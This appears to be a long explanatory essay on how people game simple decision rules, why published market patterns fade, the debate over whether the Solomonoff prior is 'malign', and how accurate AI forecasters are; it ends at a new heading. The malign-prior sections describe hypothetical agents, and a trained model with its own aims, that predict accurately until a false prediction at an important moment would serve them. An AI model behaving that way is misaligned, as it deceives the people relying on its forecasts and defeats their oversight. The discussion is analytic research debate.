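The curvature limit also makes some very simple requirements impossible to enforce. Suppose a scholarship is meant for students whose true marks are at least 50 in both mathematics and English, and students can inflate their marks by a straight-line distance of up to 10 points. The designer raises both pass marks to 60. A student with 50 and 60 can still get in by adding 10 points to the lower mark. But a student with 50 and 50 is about 14 points away from passing, so this student gives up despite deserving the scholarship. No other rule fixes this without also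 admitting someone who doesn't deserve it, because the requirement has a sharp corner, which the curvature limit doesn't allow.

Many flexible models are "universal approximators", meaning they can match practically any boundary if they are large enough. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that these models lose this ability when people game them. Suppose one good borrower has a score of 50, two bad borrowers have scores of 49 and 51, and each can change their score by up to 3 points. A rule that accepts only a score of 50 would be perfect if nobody gamed it. But any score the good borrower can reach is also within reach of at least one bad borrower, so the lender can do no better than reject everyone, which is correct for two of the three.

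Flexible rules can still be worth using. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld calculated the highest accuracy that any rule could achieve on artificial data in which good and bad cases overlapped. Gaming lowered this maximum, especially when people could change their features a lot, but when the groups overlapped heavily, it stayed well above the accuracy of linear rules. A learner might not reach this maximum in practice.

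### Gaming can make a class of rules more or less complex

The VC dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Gaming can raise or lower it. For example, the class of all rules that reject some finite list of exact scores and accept every other score can label any finite set of scores in any way, so its VC dimension is infinite. But if applicants can change their scores even slightly, everyone with a rejected score moves to a nearby accepted one. Every rule in the class then accepts everyone, so the VC dimension falls to zero.

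Gaming can also have the opposite effect and raise the VC dimension. Suppose four rules each accept a single score, 8, 11, 14 or 30, and two applicants have scores of 10 and 12. Without gaming, no rule accepts two different scores, so the VC dimension is 1. If applicants can change their scores by up to 3 points, the rule that accepts 11 lets in both applicants. The rule that accepts 8 lets in only the first, the rule that accepts 14 lets in only the second, and the rule that accepts 30 lets in neither. The four rules now label the two applicants in every possible way, so the VC dimension is 2.

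Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that gaming can't lower the VC dimension of a class of rules if that dimension is finite and rescaling the inputs leaves the class unchanged. This covers polynomials and most neural networks. They suspect, but haven't proved, that gaming never turns a finite VC dimension into an infinite one.

The argument that short descriptions protect against overfitting still holds when people game the rules, because it depends only on how few short rules there are. If people's responses depend only on the announced rule and their own features, each announced rule produces only one effective rule, so gaming can't increase the number of rules. But the designer can't use this argument to determine which of the short rules will work once people respond.

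### How do people actually respond?

To choose such a rule, the designer needs a model of the people the rule applies to, and this model can also be too simple. Most work on strategic classification assumes that people know the rule exactly and always make the best response. If so, nobody should remain just below a cut-off, because anyone that close would move up to it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that real scores often don't bunch up at decision thresholds. Many American lenders once used a credit score of 620 as the cut-off for their best loans, but scores from 2003 show no jump at 620. Restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp also don't bunch up at the points where the site rounds them to the next half star, even though an extra half star attracts customers.

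High school exams in New York used to show a jump in the number of scores at the pass mark, because teachers were raising some pupils' marks to just above it. The jump disappeared after reforms to the marking procedure in 2012. The pass mark was an extremely simple rule both before and after the reforms, but afterwards the people with a reason to game it no longer controlled the marks.

Assuming that people respond perfectly to a rule can lead designers to choose bad rules. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that under this assumption the best cut-off is extreme, and its social burden is the highest across a broad class of models. They also show that a performatively stable rule no longer exists if even a small share of people don't game. They propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly mistaken version of the rule, which smooths out jumps in people's overall response and leads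 to less severe cut-offs.

In the Kenyan experiment, Björkegren and colleagues also needed a fairly complicated model of people to find a good three-input rule. When they left out the unexplained differences in people's ability to game, their model predicted the errors of disclosed rules no better than one that assumed nobody would change their behaviour. When they assumed very large differences, it did worse.

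It is less clear whether complicated rules are harder for people to game. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) explain in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* that researchers have mostly studied linear rules because the best response to other rules is usually very hard to compute. Applicants face the same difficulty, but they only need a change that works and is within their means, and one person who finds such a change can sell it to others. Geary and colleagues also developed a method to approximate best responses to neural networks. They use it to train more robust models, but applicants with access to a network could use the same method to game it.

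### The dog, the frisbee and the banks

Some theorists argue that designers lose little by choosing simple rules. *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2020) considers a designer who wants people to put effort into real improvement, such as studying, rather than gaming. It proves that whenever any "reasonable" rule can achieve this, a linear rule can too. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* (Tang, Ho and Liu) similarly argues for linear rules when the designer wants protection against the worst that people might do.

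The best-known practical argument for simple rules comes from banking. In a 2012 speech called *The Dog and the Frisbee*, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England pointed out that a dog can catch a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving equations. Bank regulators, by contrast, had made their rules more complex, and the international Basel rules grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010.

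Bank capital rules set a minimum for a bank's capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs losses. Under the complex approach, the minimum depends on the riskiness of each asset, which large banks can often estimate with their own models. The simple alternative, the leverage ratio, compares capital with total assets and ignores risk. Haldane examined figures for about 100 large banks from the eve of the 2008 financial crisis and found that the leverage ratio was better at separating the banks that failed from those that survived.

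Haldane argued that regulators can't reliably estimate thousands of risk weights from a few rare crises, and that complexity gives banks more ways to game the rules. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. With an average risk weight of 50%, it needs capital of 4. If it revises its model so that the average weight falls to 30%, it needs only 2.4, even though its assets haven't changed.

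Critics reply that banks can game the leverage ratio as well. It requires the same capital for safe government bonds as for speculative loans, so a bank close to the limit can seek higher profits by replacing its bonds with risky loans. Haldane's evidence also came mostly from banks that had little reason to do this, because few regulators outside North America limited leverage before the crisis. The ratio might work less well once banks had to meet it, as Lucas argued about economic policy in general. The evidence doesn't show whether the leverage ratio did better because it is short or because a bank can't adjust its total assets as easily as its own estimates of risk.

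Regulators eventually adopted both rules. Under the 2010 Basel III reforms, banks must meet the risk-weighted requirement and also hold capital equal to at least 3% of a broad measure of their assets. The bank that revised its model would then need capital of 3 instead of 2.4, and a bank that replaced its bonds with risky loans would face a higher risk-weighted requirement.

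## Do simple patterns in markets survive being discovered?

A lender's rule can stop working because applicants respond to it. A pattern in share prices, although nobody designed it, can also stop working because traders who know it can make money from it, and their trades change the prices.

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2009), in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, illustrates this with a biased coin that has landed heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 10/11 on the next toss. Yudkowsky argues that someone who reasons this way about prices will lose money, because everyone else has seen the same run and already acted on it. The example is a deliberate exaggeration, since betting on a real coin changes the price of the bet but not the coin. Once everyone has seen nine heads, a ticket that pays $1 for heads should cost about 91 cents, so the ticket is no longer a bargain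 even though heads is still likely.

### How trading removes a pattern

Yudkowsky mentions that the Dow Jones share index once tended to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays, until people noticed and published the effect. Suppose a share closes at $99 every Friday and $100 every Monday. A trader who buys on Friday and sells on Monday makes $1, but the purchase pushes Friday's price up and the sale pushes Monday's price down. If every $10 million traded this way moves each price by 5 cents, then n such amounts leave a gap, in dollars, of

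gap = 1.00 − 0.10·n

Suppose also that buying and selling a share costs 20 cents in total. Traders then gain from adding money until n = 8, when the gap is 20 cents. Their $80 million has removed four-fifths of the pattern, and nobody gains from removing the rest. The forecast "Monday's price will be 20 cents higher" is then a fixed point.

An analyst who has only the prices sees a simple rule fail. One short equation covers the periods before and after the pattern's discovery if it includes the amount of money trading on the pattern, just as a record of the forecasts made the traffic on the app's road easy to describe. But investment funds usually keep their positions secret, so the analyst rarely knows this amount.

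Discovery can also reverse a pattern. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, two shares have historically moved in opposite directions, so owning both seems safe. Hedge funds borrow money to buy the pair. When one share falls far enough, the funds have to sell both to repay their loans, and the two prices fall together.

### The El Farol bar

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) built a model of people who try to predict one another. It is based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up, so each person goes only if they expect fewer than 60. They know only the attendance in past weeks.

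A forecast can turn out wrong because everyone shares it. If 100 people all expect a bar to be quiet, they all go, and if they all expect it to be crowded, nobody does. Attendance jumps from 100 to zero once the shared forecast passes the level people consider too crowded, so no shared forecast comes true.

Arthur therefore gave people different forecasting rules. The computer drew several rules at random for each person from a stock of several dozen simple ones. Each person used whichever of their own rules had been most accurate so far. Suppose the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Some of Arthur's rules would then give these forecasts:

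| Rule | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 35 | Go |
| Last week's number reflected around 50 | 65 | Stay at home |
| Same as two weeks ago | 22 | Go |
| Same as five weeks ago | 76 | Stay at home |

Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always settled at 60. On average, 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and 60% forecast fewer, although the particular rules in use kept changing. If 70% of them predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would go. Rules that predicted low numbers would then look accurate, more people would adopt them, and attendance would recover. Cycles also disappeared quickly. If several people expected a crowd because there had been one three weeks earlier, they stayed home and broke the cycle.

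The model therefore has one very simple regularity that survives, the average of 60, while its weekly patterns do not. Knowing the average doesn't help anyone decide whether to go this Thursday. Arthur found these results in computer experiments rather than proving them, but they held for different numbers and types of rules. They depend on people having different sets of rules. If everyone had the same set and the same record of past attendance, they would all pick the same rule, and attendance would always be 0 or 100. The same could happen to AI forecasters that make the same errors.

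Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised the problem in 1997 as the Minority Game, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*. Players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. This is closer to a market, where a seller does best when most others want to buy.

### What happened to 97 published patterns

Finance journals have published many variables that predict which shares will do better. Evidence on whether they kept working after publication was contradictory. Returns to buying recent winners rose after a 1993 paper described the pattern. But funds built on two other patterns, the higher returns of small companies and of shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts, failed to beat the market.

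McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each predictor, they simulated a portfolio that buys the 20% of shares with the highest predicted returns and sells short the 20% with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing a share and selling it, which makes money if the price falls.

A published pattern can fade even if no trader has heard of it. If researchers test 1,000 worthless variables, about 50 will pass the usual 5% test by luck, and journals mostly print the successes. A pattern found by luck should not continue past the end of the researchers' data, but traders mostly learn of a pattern later, when the paper circulates. McLean and Pontiff used the gap between the end of a study's data and its publication, which averaged 56 months, to separate the effect of luck from the effect of traders learning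 about the pattern.

| Period | Average return per month (%) | Fall from original data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 0.582 | – |
| After the data end, before publication | 0.432 | 26 |
| After publication | 0.245 | 58 |

McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26 percentage points of the decline in returns to statistical bias, because some traders may have read drafts before publication. They estimate that trading by informed investors removed at least the remaining 32 points. The average pattern lost more than half its return, and the tests rejected both "no decline" and "complete disappearance". Trading also became cheaper over the years, which could have weakened all patterns at once. When they compared each pattern only with others in the same month, the fall after publication was still 53%.

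The estimates are less precise than they look. McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, with 82 predictors, put the two declines at about 10% and 35%. In the final version, returns held up for a year after the original data ended, then dropped by more than a third while the papers were still unpublished. They stayed at about that level for the first two years after publication and dropped further in the third. This timing is consistent with knowledge spreading slowly among traders, but also with a statistical bias larger than 26%.

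In *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns*, Linnainmaa and Roberts (2017) doubt how much investors learn about mispriced shares from academic research. When they examined a longer history of the market, few patterns persisted outside the original data. If a pattern was only luck, it would have disappeared even if no one had traded on it.

Most of the patterns were present in the original data. For 85 of the 97, McLean and Pontiff reproduced the result with a t-statistic above 1.5, a fairly lenient standard, and the percentage declines hardly changed when they dropped the other 12. Reproducing a result with the same years of data shows that the researchers calculated correctly, but it doesn't rule out luck in those years.

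Traders' behaviour is better evidence that they did respond. Short sellers were already betting slightly more against the shares that a pattern predicted would do badly than against those it predicted would do well. After publication, this difference roughly tripled. Publication also changed which portfolios moved together. Before publication, a portfolio tended to gain 0.75% when other unpublished portfolios gained 1%, and it had no relation to published ones. Afterwards, it tended to gain less than 0.1% when unpublished portfolios gained 1%, and about 0.64% when other published ones did. Traders who bought and sold on several published patterns at once would cause this change, much as in Yudkowsky's example of the two shares, but luck in the original data would not.

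The study gives little evidence that simpler patterns fade faster. Patterns that need only prices and trading volumes faded the most, but the difference from the rest could have been due to chance. Ratios of price to accounting figures, which are also very simple, faded the least.

### Why part of the return remains

In the Friday example, trading stopped when the profit no longer covered a cost of 20 cents. Economists call obstacles like this cost limits to arbitrage, where arbitrage means trading that corrects a wrong price. Risk is another obstacle. A trader who buys an underpriced share can lose money if the company has bad news, and the price may move further from its proper value before it returns. A fund manager may not be able to wait, since clients often withdraw their money after losses.

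If these obstacles protect patterns, the patterns should last longer in shares that are hard to trade. McLean and Pontiff did find that, after publication, returns were higher for portfolios of small companies, rarely traded shares and shares with large price swings unrelated to the wider market.

A pattern can also last because it pays people for something they dislike. Suppose some shares earn more on average because they do badly in recessions, when investors most need money. Publishing this fact gives nobody a reason to buy more of these shares, so the higher return should continue.

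### Trading on a language model's reading of the news

A more recent test uses a language model, which can read thousands of headlines cheaply. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked GPT-4 whether each headline was good or bad for a company's share price. The latest version of the paper, from October 2025, covers 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. All the headlines were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised what happened next.

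On 93% of days, shares with good overnight headlines had outperformed those with bad ones by the time the market opened. Nobody could profit from this, because prices had already moved by then. But prices then drifted a little further in the same direction, so buying the good-news shares at the opening and selling the bad-news shares short earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

The strategy's return shrank over time. The table gives its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much the return varies, scaled to a year. The last column is an approximate standard error, calculated assuming that one day's return is independent of the next.

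| Period | Sharpe ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.6 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that the spread of language models among investors helped cause the decline, but they call this evidence only suggestive. The largest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT until November 2022 or GPT-4 until the following March, though some hedge funds adopted earlier models in 2022. The fall from 6.54 to 1.22 is only about twice its standard error, and the 6.54 figure covers a single quarter. Changing market conditions could also explain some of the decline.

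The limits to arbitrage are easier to see in these data. The drift after a headline was more than five times as strong for small companies as for others. Trading costs of 0.05% for each purchase and sale cut the strategy's total gain from about 700% to just over 300%, and at 0.20% the strategy lost money. Most investors therefore could not have removed the drift at a profit. Lopez-Lira told i3 Invest (*Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*) that the basic strategy had probably already stopped working but might do better in less efficient markets.

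Other studies of language models provide less evidence about whether such patterns last. Kirtac and Germano (2024), in *Sentiment trading with large language models*, report a gain of 355% between August 2021 and July 2023 from a similar strategy using OPT, an open model from Meta. But they chose their test articles at random from the same years as the training articles. This tests the model on news it hasn't seen, but doesn't test whether a pattern learned in one year still works in the next. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) finds that simple prompts now produce inconsistent returns, and that models can beat the market but don't do so reliably when they work alone. It doesn't show whether the same prompts would have worked better a few years earlier.

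### ChatGPT expects winners to keep winning

A forecaster can also fail in a market by choosing the wrong simple pattern. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) used contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do the following week. The researchers gave GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, the previous 12 weeks of returns for the same shares, without company names, and asked it to rank the shares.

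GPT-4o ranked recent winners highest. It gave last week's return more than ten times as much weight as the return from the week before, while the human contestants gave it about three times as much. Recent winners actually tended to do slightly worse afterwards, so the shares GPT-4o ranked highly earned less on average. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet put a similar emphasis on recent months when asked about the whole American market.

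A formula based on past rankings, mainly last week's, accounted for 82% of the variation in GPT-4o's answers, so the model roughly followed the rule "last week's winners will win again". But "last week's winners will lose" is just as short, so a preference for simplicity can't explain why the model followed the wrong rule. Chen and colleagues think the model picked up a common human habit from its training text. The prompt also had no instruction to consider how other traders would react.

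Economists had documented these reversals by 1990, but the pattern was still there more than two decades later, in contests from the years before Forcerank closed in 2018. Trading costs may be why it lasted, since profiting from weekly reversals means replacing much of a portfolio every week.

### Patterns that nobody gains by breaking

Yudkowsky limits the claim to markets and says that ordinary induction works well for other human behaviour. This exemption is too broad, because drivers who avoid a road that an app shows as busy also weaken the pattern they have learned. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposes a better criterion, that a pattern disappears only if someone can profit from it.

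But profit can also preserve a pattern. The same reader points out that two shares in one company always have almost the same price. If one became cheaper, traders would buy it and sell the other until the prices matched again. Everyone knows this pattern, and it persists because traders make money by removing the exceptions to it.

Outside markets, people can often profit from a pattern without weakening it. A supermarket that notices its customers buy more ice cream in hot weather orders more for the next warm weekend. The shop earns more, and its customers have no reason to change what they buy. In other cases, anyone who breaks the pattern is worse off. Everyone in France knows that cars keep to the right, but a driver who responded by keeping to the left would risk a crash. The decline of published trading strategies is therefore poor evidence that patterns like these will fade once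 AI systems learn them.

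## Can agents exploit the simplicity prior itself?

Paul Christiano, who helped propose reflective oracles, argued in a 2016 blog post that agents could influence the Solomonoff mixture from inside its hypotheses. Some of the programs in the mixture describe whole universes, perhaps with intelligent life. If the inhabitants foresaw that someone elsewhere would use the mixture to make decisions, they might try to shape its predictions. Christiano therefore called the prior "malign".

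These inhabitants exist only as part of a hypothesis, but their actions affect what it predicts, because the hypothesis predicts whatever its program outputs.

### The argument step by step

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) sets out the argument with examples. It can be reduced to six steps:

1. Some very short programs describe universes in which intelligent agents evolve. One candidate is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules.
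2. Each program also needs an output rule, such as "report the state of this cell every thousand steps". Agents who understand their own physics can guess which output rules are simple and control what those rules read.
3. Some of these agents want influence in other universes. They work out who uses a simplicity prior for important decisions, and what data those users have seen.
4. They write out the same data. Their program then fits the user's observations perfectly, so no observation counts against it.
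5. At least one such program is no longer than the shortest direct description of the user's data, so it has at least as much weight.
6. Just before an important decision, the agents write something different. The mixture predicts it with high probability, and the user acts on the prediction.

Step 5 is the most doubtful. To see how much depends on it, suppose a direct description of a camera's data takes 500 bits and a program containing agents takes 480, 500 or 520 (all invented lengths). Both hypotheses fit all the data so far but disagree about the next observation.

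| Length of the agents' program (bits) | Odds, agents' program to direct description | Probability of the outcome the agents chose |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 500 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 520 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

A difference of 40 bits, the length of a five-letter word in ordinary computer text, separates almost complete control from almost none.

Mark Xu argues that the agents' program needs no extra instruction, and so no extra length, to match the data up to some date and then switch. The program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the switch follows from what the agents in it decide.

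### How long is each description?

A direct description of the camera's data must include the laws of physics and an output rule, which locates the camera among everything that ever happens and converts its physical state into zeros and ones. This output rule could be much longer than the laws. The agents can shorten their own output rule by writing their message where a simple rule would read it, which the camera's builders had no reason to do.

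The agents can also ignore most users. Mark Xu guesses that they would care only about the one user in a million or a billion whose programming language happens to give the agents' universe a short description, and about one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on these cases would gain them 30 to 40 bits.

Mark Xu suggests that specifying the universe itself takes about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The Game of Life's rules take roughly 4 bytes in the most favourable language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8, and an output rule 2. The 8 bytes are a non-expert's guess, and Xu's range for the total is 10 to 1,000 bytes. That range spans almost 8,000 bits, while a difference of 40 bits was enough to reverse the result in the table. A reviewer of the essay objected that the argument depends on how many short programs contain such agents and how many contain users of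 the prior, and that neither the essay nor the objections it discusses provide these counts.

In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Michael Cohen (2021) doubts that the agents could control their program's output at all. In Cohen's model, the output goes to a separate tape that has no effect on the simulated universe, so its inhabitants can learn almost nothing about it. For every program that writes a 1 at a given point, an equally short one writes a 0. Christiano replied that the agents don't need to know the output rule. They can send the same message in many ways at once, and the programs that garble it will be ruled out when they fail to match the data. The symmetry between 0 and 1 also halves the weight of the direct description, so it favours neither side.

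Cohen then estimated the length of each part of the agents' program. For comparison, Cohen considered a program that searches possible worlds for data that matter to important decisions but contains no agents who could later depart from those data.

| Part of the description | Cohen's estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 |
| The program has produced no output before then | 18 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 |
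| They decide to copy data behind important decisions | 15 |
| They depart from the data at a chosen moment | 5 |
| Total for the agents' program | 96 |
| Program that searches for important data directly | 30 |

On these figures, the direct search is 2^66 times as probable. Christiano answered that a program could instead search for messages that agents had deliberately made easy to find, which would be simpler than searching for important data. Cohen agreed that this would save many bits, and tentatively put the two searches within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Christiano still thought the agents would win easily. Cohen also said an hour's further thought might move the 40-bit estimate to anywhere between 18 and 150, so these estimates are too uncertain to settle which program is shorter.

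### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth, who extended the results on reflective oracles, had rejected Christiano's argument because the agents' program would also have to specify our planet, and so could save no bits over a direct description of our data. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth partly withdraws this objection. The Solomonoff mixture isn't limited to data from devices that somebody built. It also covers data from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a direct description needs bits to pick out a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. Agents who only want to influence decision-makers would never simulate the view from inside a star, so their program gets most of that information without using extra bits.

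Wyeth finds it unclear whether this saving is larger than the number of bits needed to describe the agents' universe. The agents would also have to evolve fairly early, since a very late date in a universe's history can take many bits to specify. They would have to care a great deal about other universes, have computing power to spare, and perhaps coordinate with rivals in further universes. Wyeth concludes that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed", but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

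Wei Dai defends the argument by imagining agents who run a trillion simulations of our world, each with about the same weight as the real one. Wyeth denies that a trillion copies carry a trillion times the weight of one, because a program that predicts the data from a particular copy has to specify which copy. Specifying one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of having so many.

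### One large error within the bound

The regret bound seems to offer protection, because it limits the mixture's total extra loss no matter which hypotheses the mixture contains. In his review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth argues on similar grounds that agents in the hypotheses lose all their influence given enough data. A hypothesis loses weight each time its agents make the mixture predict badly.

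In the invented example, the direct description is 500 bits long, so the mixture's total loss can exceed that description's loss by at most 500 bits. If the agents' program takes 480 bits and they depart from the truth once, the mixture loses about 20 bits. The bound therefore allows up to 25 errors of this size and doesn't restrict when they happen. A reply to Wentworth points out that the agents can predict perfectly until they recognise an important decision on which the user will get no feedback, or none in time to recover. Wentworth accepted that feedback was closer to the main problem.

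The same disagreement recurs in the comments on Wyeth's post. One commenter proposes a computable version of the mixture that gives equal weight to all programs up to a fixed length and limits their running time. It has a similar bound on total error, and the commenter expects it to behave sensibly. Another replies that a program with aims of its own could also have an excellent average score and make false predictions only when they matter, and offers perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bounds exclude such programs. The second commenter is right that the bound doesn't exclude them. It therefore permits a serious error, but the agents' program would still need to be short enough to cause one.

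Wyeth argues that experience should eventually weaken the agents' hypothesis. Moments that are short to describe become rarer as time passes, so a predictor that keeps seeing important moments go by normally will come to doubt that anyone intervenes. This could take many years. Threats can last longer than promises, because a user who obeys never finds out whether disobedience would have been punished. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves a related result about AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using the Solomonoff mixture. AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct its prior, so a badly chosen programming language can bias its behaviour indefinitely, even without hostile agents in its hypotheses.

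The guarantee for large data sets can fail when the environment reacts to the learner. Wentworth expects that a better treatment of such environments would also remove the problem of malign agents. His critic doubts this, because the problem seems to remain when a reflective oracle replaces the mixture.

### Could the agents carry out the plan?

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist asks how agents in a computable universe could find anyone who uses the mixture, which is incomputable. They could simulate only people who use a computable substitute. Anyone choosing a substitute for practical use would favour programs that answer quickly, and a program that runs an entire universe before producing any output is extremely slow. The agents could therefore influence only the ideal mixture, whose use they couldn't predict.

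Commenters replied that the agents don't have to simulate their target in full. For example, if a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess whom it will trust and adjust their advice without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist answered that small errors might grow, because the agents' approximation of the mixture would contain other agents, who rely on a cruder approximation, and so on. A commenter countered that some chess programs play well even though they treat the opponent's later moves as random. The chess example makes the agents' task look less hopeless, but it doesn't show that an approximation would be good enough for them to choose the right message.

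The agents also need a reason to try to exploit the prior. If many universes contain agents with opposite aims, their efforts might cancel out. Mark Xu replies that prior weight falls so steeply with description length that the simplest such universe could dominate, or that 100 equal rivals could each act with a probability of 1%. Acting that rarely would lower each one's weight by a factor of 100, which is only about 7 bits.

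Another proposal is for users to ignore any hypothesis that looks like an attempt to manipulate them, so that the agents would have nothing to gain. In the comments under Wyeth's post, a critic objects that a user can't easily identify such hypotheses, because to the user they are just beliefs about the world, such as a sudden conviction that almost every action will end in disaster. Defenders of the proposal want the user to reason about its own policy before consulting those beliefs, but they haven't worked out the decision theory this requires.

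### The ideal mixture and trained networks

*Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025. The central question in the exchanges between Christiano, Cohen and Wyeth remains open for the ideal mixture, because nobody has written out the two programs and compared their lengths. Such agents plausibly have some influence on some predictions. The claim that they would control important predictions depends on differences of a few dozen bits between program lengths, and nobody knows those lengths to within hundreds of bits.

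Claims about existing AI systems need further assumptions, since none of them can run the mixture. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents language models as approximations to it, but a model could approximate its predictions of ordinary text without including the mixture's strangest hypotheses. A neural network does far too little computation for each word to run a universe until life evolves.

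Some researchers think the problem doesn't depend on the mixture. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument mostly doesn't need Solomonoff induction. Vanessa Kosoy, in another review of Xu's essay, argues that a powerful AI would not need to run these universes, because it could reason in general terms about who might be simulating it and what they would want. Kosoy thinks the danger arises if the AI favours simple explanations and its hypotheses describe its own observations instead of the world as a whole. A hypothesis about simulators then explains why the AI sees what it sees, which the true laws of physics leave unexplained. Kosoy proposes using hypotheses about the world alone. The malign hypotheses would remain, but Kosoy expects them to lose their enormous advantage in length.

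A commenter under nostalgebraist's post thinks all this is irrelevant in practice, because an AI developed from a language model would probably reject such conclusions, as people do. Even a commenter who defended the argument against Wentworth thought it "unlikely to be very important in realistic cases".

Mark Xu reports that Christiano makes roughly the same argument about the implicit prior of neural networks, which is training's tendency to find some solutions more readily than others. The worry is that training could produce a model with its own aims, which predicts well until a false prediction would serve those aims. Such a model would not need another universe or a 480-bit program. Whether training produces one depends on the network, the data and what the training rewards, so its likelihood can't be estimated from the description lengths in the debate about the Solomonoff mixture.

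## Consequences for AI forecasting

People now trade and plan using AI forecasts, and their actions can change the events being forecast. Hostile agents inside hypotheses are a remote concern for existing AI forecasters by comparison.

### How good AI forecasters are

The forecasting website Metaculus holds regular contests between a team of the best AI systems and a team of ten professional human forecasters. The score compares the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcomes, and zero means a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team scored −20.03, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the humans did. In summer 2026, it scored −0.26, or about 0.3% less. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a gap this small could easily be chance, although four of the ten humans still beat every individual AI system.

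ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human predictions date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. The Metaculus contest avoids both problems, because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems in the same season and can discuss them. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best humans.

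Some of this accuracy comes from other forecasters. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the benchmark shows each forecaster the current price or crowd forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than this price and that none did demonstrably better. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own simple AI forecasters scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. The system explained that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one of its forecasts.

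### Who acts on the forecasts

Traders were among the first to use these systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) reports that one company's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a large prediction market. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems had arrived. In September 2026, the investing app Public began offering software agents that trade on Kalshi or use its odds as a signal for trading other investments. Grigera Naón's *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (2026) explains that customers approve fixed rules, which the agent then carries out automatically.

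AI forecasts also reach people who don't trade. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts from three AI companies next to those of experts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the AI forecasting companies.

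If AI systems follow market prices and traders follow AI systems, errors can grow. Suppose an AI forecast rises by 0.9 points for each point the market price rises, and traders then raise the price by 0.5 points for each point the forecast rises. A mistaken trade that initially moves the price by 1 point will eventually move it by 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 points.

The benchmarks don't measure how people react to forecasts. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus gave AI systems an hour and a half to answer each question and hid their forecasts, so the public had nothing to react to. Tests on past questions can't measure reactions either, because the events are already over. In those tests, a model may also have learned the answers in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, cites evidence that models can't reliably forecast as if they hadn't been trained on the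 outcome.

Hidden forecasts are good for comparing skill, but they produce a misleading record for a learner with a simplicity prior. Forecasts never affect outcomes in that record, so when the learner's owner began to publish them, the learner would still believe that they have no effect.

### A scoring rule that rewards steering

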